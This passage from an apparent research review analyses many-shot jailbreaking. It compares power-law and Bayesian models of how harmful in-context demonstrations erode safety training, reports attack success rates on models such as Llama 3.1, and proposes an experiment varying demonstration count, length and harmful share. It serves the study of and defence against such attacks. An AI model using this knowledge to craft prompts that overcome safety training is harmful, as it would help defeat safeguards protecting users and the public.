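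The check works only if each demonstration supplies the same amount of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence grew more slowly than the number of demonstrations. If evidence grows with the square root of that number, the first tenfold cut raises the Bayesian count from 191 to 339 at the 50% target and from 89 to 197 at the 10% target. The increase then depends on the target, as it does in the power law.

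Two research groups found that ordinary safety training changes a model's starting point more than its rate of in-context learning. Anil and colleagues reported a higher intercept with the same exponent. Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian curve to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, which may be the same effect as the higher intercept. Enough demonstrations still overcame the lower prior.

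Arora and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning in toy models, training each model to favour one of the five artificial sources that had generated its original training data. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, and larger models needed more of it before the prior shifted. A second method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also changed the model's knowledge of the sources. As that training increased, all four of the curves compared fitted worse. So even if the Bayesian account is right, heavy training may do more than add a fixed number of demonstrations.

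### Direct comparisons of fit

The curve that Arora and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule predicts the probability of the next answer after $n$ demonstrations:

$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,\kappa n+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,\kappa n} + \rho_- P_-^{\,\kappa n}}.$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior for the demonstrated behaviour and $\rho_-$ the prior for the alternative. $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of the answer under each, and $\kappa$ measures how much the model learns from one demonstration. The curve starts at a weighted average of $P_-$ and $P_+$ and rises towards $P_+$. Each demonstration adds $\kappa \ln(P_+/P_-)$ to the log-odds, so this is the two-mode model with a fixed amount of evidence per demonstration.

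The researchers compared it with the power law, a version of the power law that stays finite at zero, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of the count. The table gives each curve's typical error as a percentage of the average probability. The middle column is the hardest test, because they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the other 95%.

| Curve | Toy models, all points | Toy models, predicted from first 5% | Seven real models |
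|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power law | 2.7 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| Logistic | 2.7 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Bayesian | 2.8 | 4.9 | 16.3 |

On the toy data, the Bayesian curve fitted slightly worse than the others but was the best at predicting results for longer prompts from shorter ones. This matters because such forecasting is the main practical use of these curves. But the toy models learned from a mixture of five sources, which is the kind of setting the Bayesian curve assumes. On the real models, the errors were nearly equal, and only the logistic curve differed significantly from the Bayesian one, fitting slightly better.

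The comparison is also a weak test for rare answers, where the laws differ most clearly. Arora and colleagues measured errors in the probabilities themselves, so a curve that predicts one in a hundred where the truth is one in ten thousand incurs almost no penalty. Under the power law with no floor, each doubling of the number of demonstrations cuts the negative log-likelihood by the same proportion. In the Bayesian example with a prior of 0.1% and 0.5 units per demonstration, the four doublings from 1 to 16 demonstrations cut it by 8%, 17%, 40% and 90%. On logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line, while the Bayesian curve bends sharply downwards.

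Claude 2.0's results on deception look more like the first curve, and its results on discrimination look more like the second, so a single law may not cover every kind of request.

Bigelow and colleagues steered a model with an added vector and found, in five domains of personality, that a stronger vector predictably shifted the learning curve further. The effects of the vector and the demonstrations were additive. A small change in either could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour near the point where the two behaviours are equally likely, although the underlying belief moved gradually. The power law has no term for steering, so the result favours the Bayesian account, at least for personality questions.

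### Curves that fall

Under either law, success cannot fall as harmful demonstrations accumulate, because the negative log-likelihood in a power law with a positive exponent only decreases, and evidence for the harmful mode in the two-mode model only raises that mode's probability. Yet in tests by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 49% of requests after two medium-length demonstrations and 4% after eight. The log-odds fell by 3.1, as if each of the six added demonstrations had supplied about half a unit of evidence for refusing.

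The Bayesian model can explain the decline if harmful demonstrations sometimes count as evidence for the safe mode, as they might for a model trained to recognise many-shot attacks. That assumption would not explain the rebound on Llama 70B, where the log-odds rose by 4.9 between 256 and 512 demonstrations. Llama would also have to stop treating the pattern as an attack, perhaps because it loses ability near the end of its context window.

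Another possibility is that the starting point moves because the role-play instruction loses influence as more text follows it. Both laws could still describe the effect of the demonstrations, with the instruction's fading influence as a separate effect. This explanation does not fit every case, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues also saw success on Llama 3.1 8B peak at 64 demonstrations in their version of the attack.

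The specific harmful answers that the power law describes can become more probable even while harmful answers as a whole become rarer, so a falling success rate does not strictly refute the law. The success rate and the probability of those specific answers had already diverged on Llama 3.1 8B in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

The published comparisons of fit can't show how either law should change. Arora and colleagues discarded the last 10% of each model's context window because many models performed worse there. That was sensible for studying in-context learning, but it removed much of the region where a rebound would appear.

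### An experiment to separate the accounts

Researchers could separate the accounts by changing the number of demonstrations, their length and the harmful share independently. Suppose they test 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens each. The demonstrations then take up the following numbers of tokens:

| Demonstrations | 64 tokens each | 256 tokens each | 1,024 tokens each |
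|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| 256 | 16,384 | 65,536 | 262,144 |

Several combinations have the same total length, so the researchers can compare 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations at 4,096 tokens, for example. Testing each combination with none, half or all of the demonstrations harmful gives 36 conditions, plus one with no demonstrations. With 200 target requests per condition, each model gives 7,400 answers, and a measured rate of 50% in one condition would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

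Longer harmful answers may supply more evidence as well as more text, so one version of the test should lengthen the answers and another should keep them short and add neutral text. The harmless demonstrations also need two versions, one in which the assistant answers ordinary requests and one in which it refuses harmful ones. All prompts should use a neutral instruction and an unaltered target request. Asking ordinary questions after the same prompts would show whether the model can still use its context.

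The models should be current and have context windows large enough for the longest prompts. Commercial providers often withhold the probabilities needed to compute negative log-likelihood, so some of the models should be open ones that allow both measures. For the success rate, two judges should score every answer and people should check a sample.

Four shot counts are too few to distinguish a power law from an S-curve. Researchers could test the open models at shot counts doubling from 1 to 512, with demonstrations of one fixed length, then fit both curves to the results up to 32 shots and compare how well each predicts the rest. Repeating this on versions of one model with increasing amounts of safety training would test whether the training adds to the number of shots an attack needs or multiplies it.

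| Result | Account it would favour |
|---|---|
| Each doubling cuts the negative log-likelihood by the same proportion, and more harmful demonstrations raise success at equal length | Every demonstration adds to the effect along a power law |
| Log-odds rise in steps that depend on the strength of the demonstrations, and strong ones succeed at low counts | A few strong demonstrations suffice |
| Prompts of equal length give equal success, whatever the count or harmful share | Prompt length does the damage |
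| Neutral text weakens refusal, and restoring attention to the target request brings refusal back | Attention dilution |

The last row requires access to the model's attention, because success rates alone would not distinguish dilution from any other effect of length. The first two rows are also compatible with each other if evidence accumulates with diminishing returns. In that case, we would have to use the predictions for high counts to distinguish the curves.

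A mixed result is quite possible, with the harmful share determining attack success up to 16,384 tokens and harmless prompts starting to weaken refusal only at 65,536 or 262,144. If the model's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell at those longer lengths, the failures to refuse would probably reflect a general loss of ability. If its accuracy held up, long prompts would be weakening refusal specifically.
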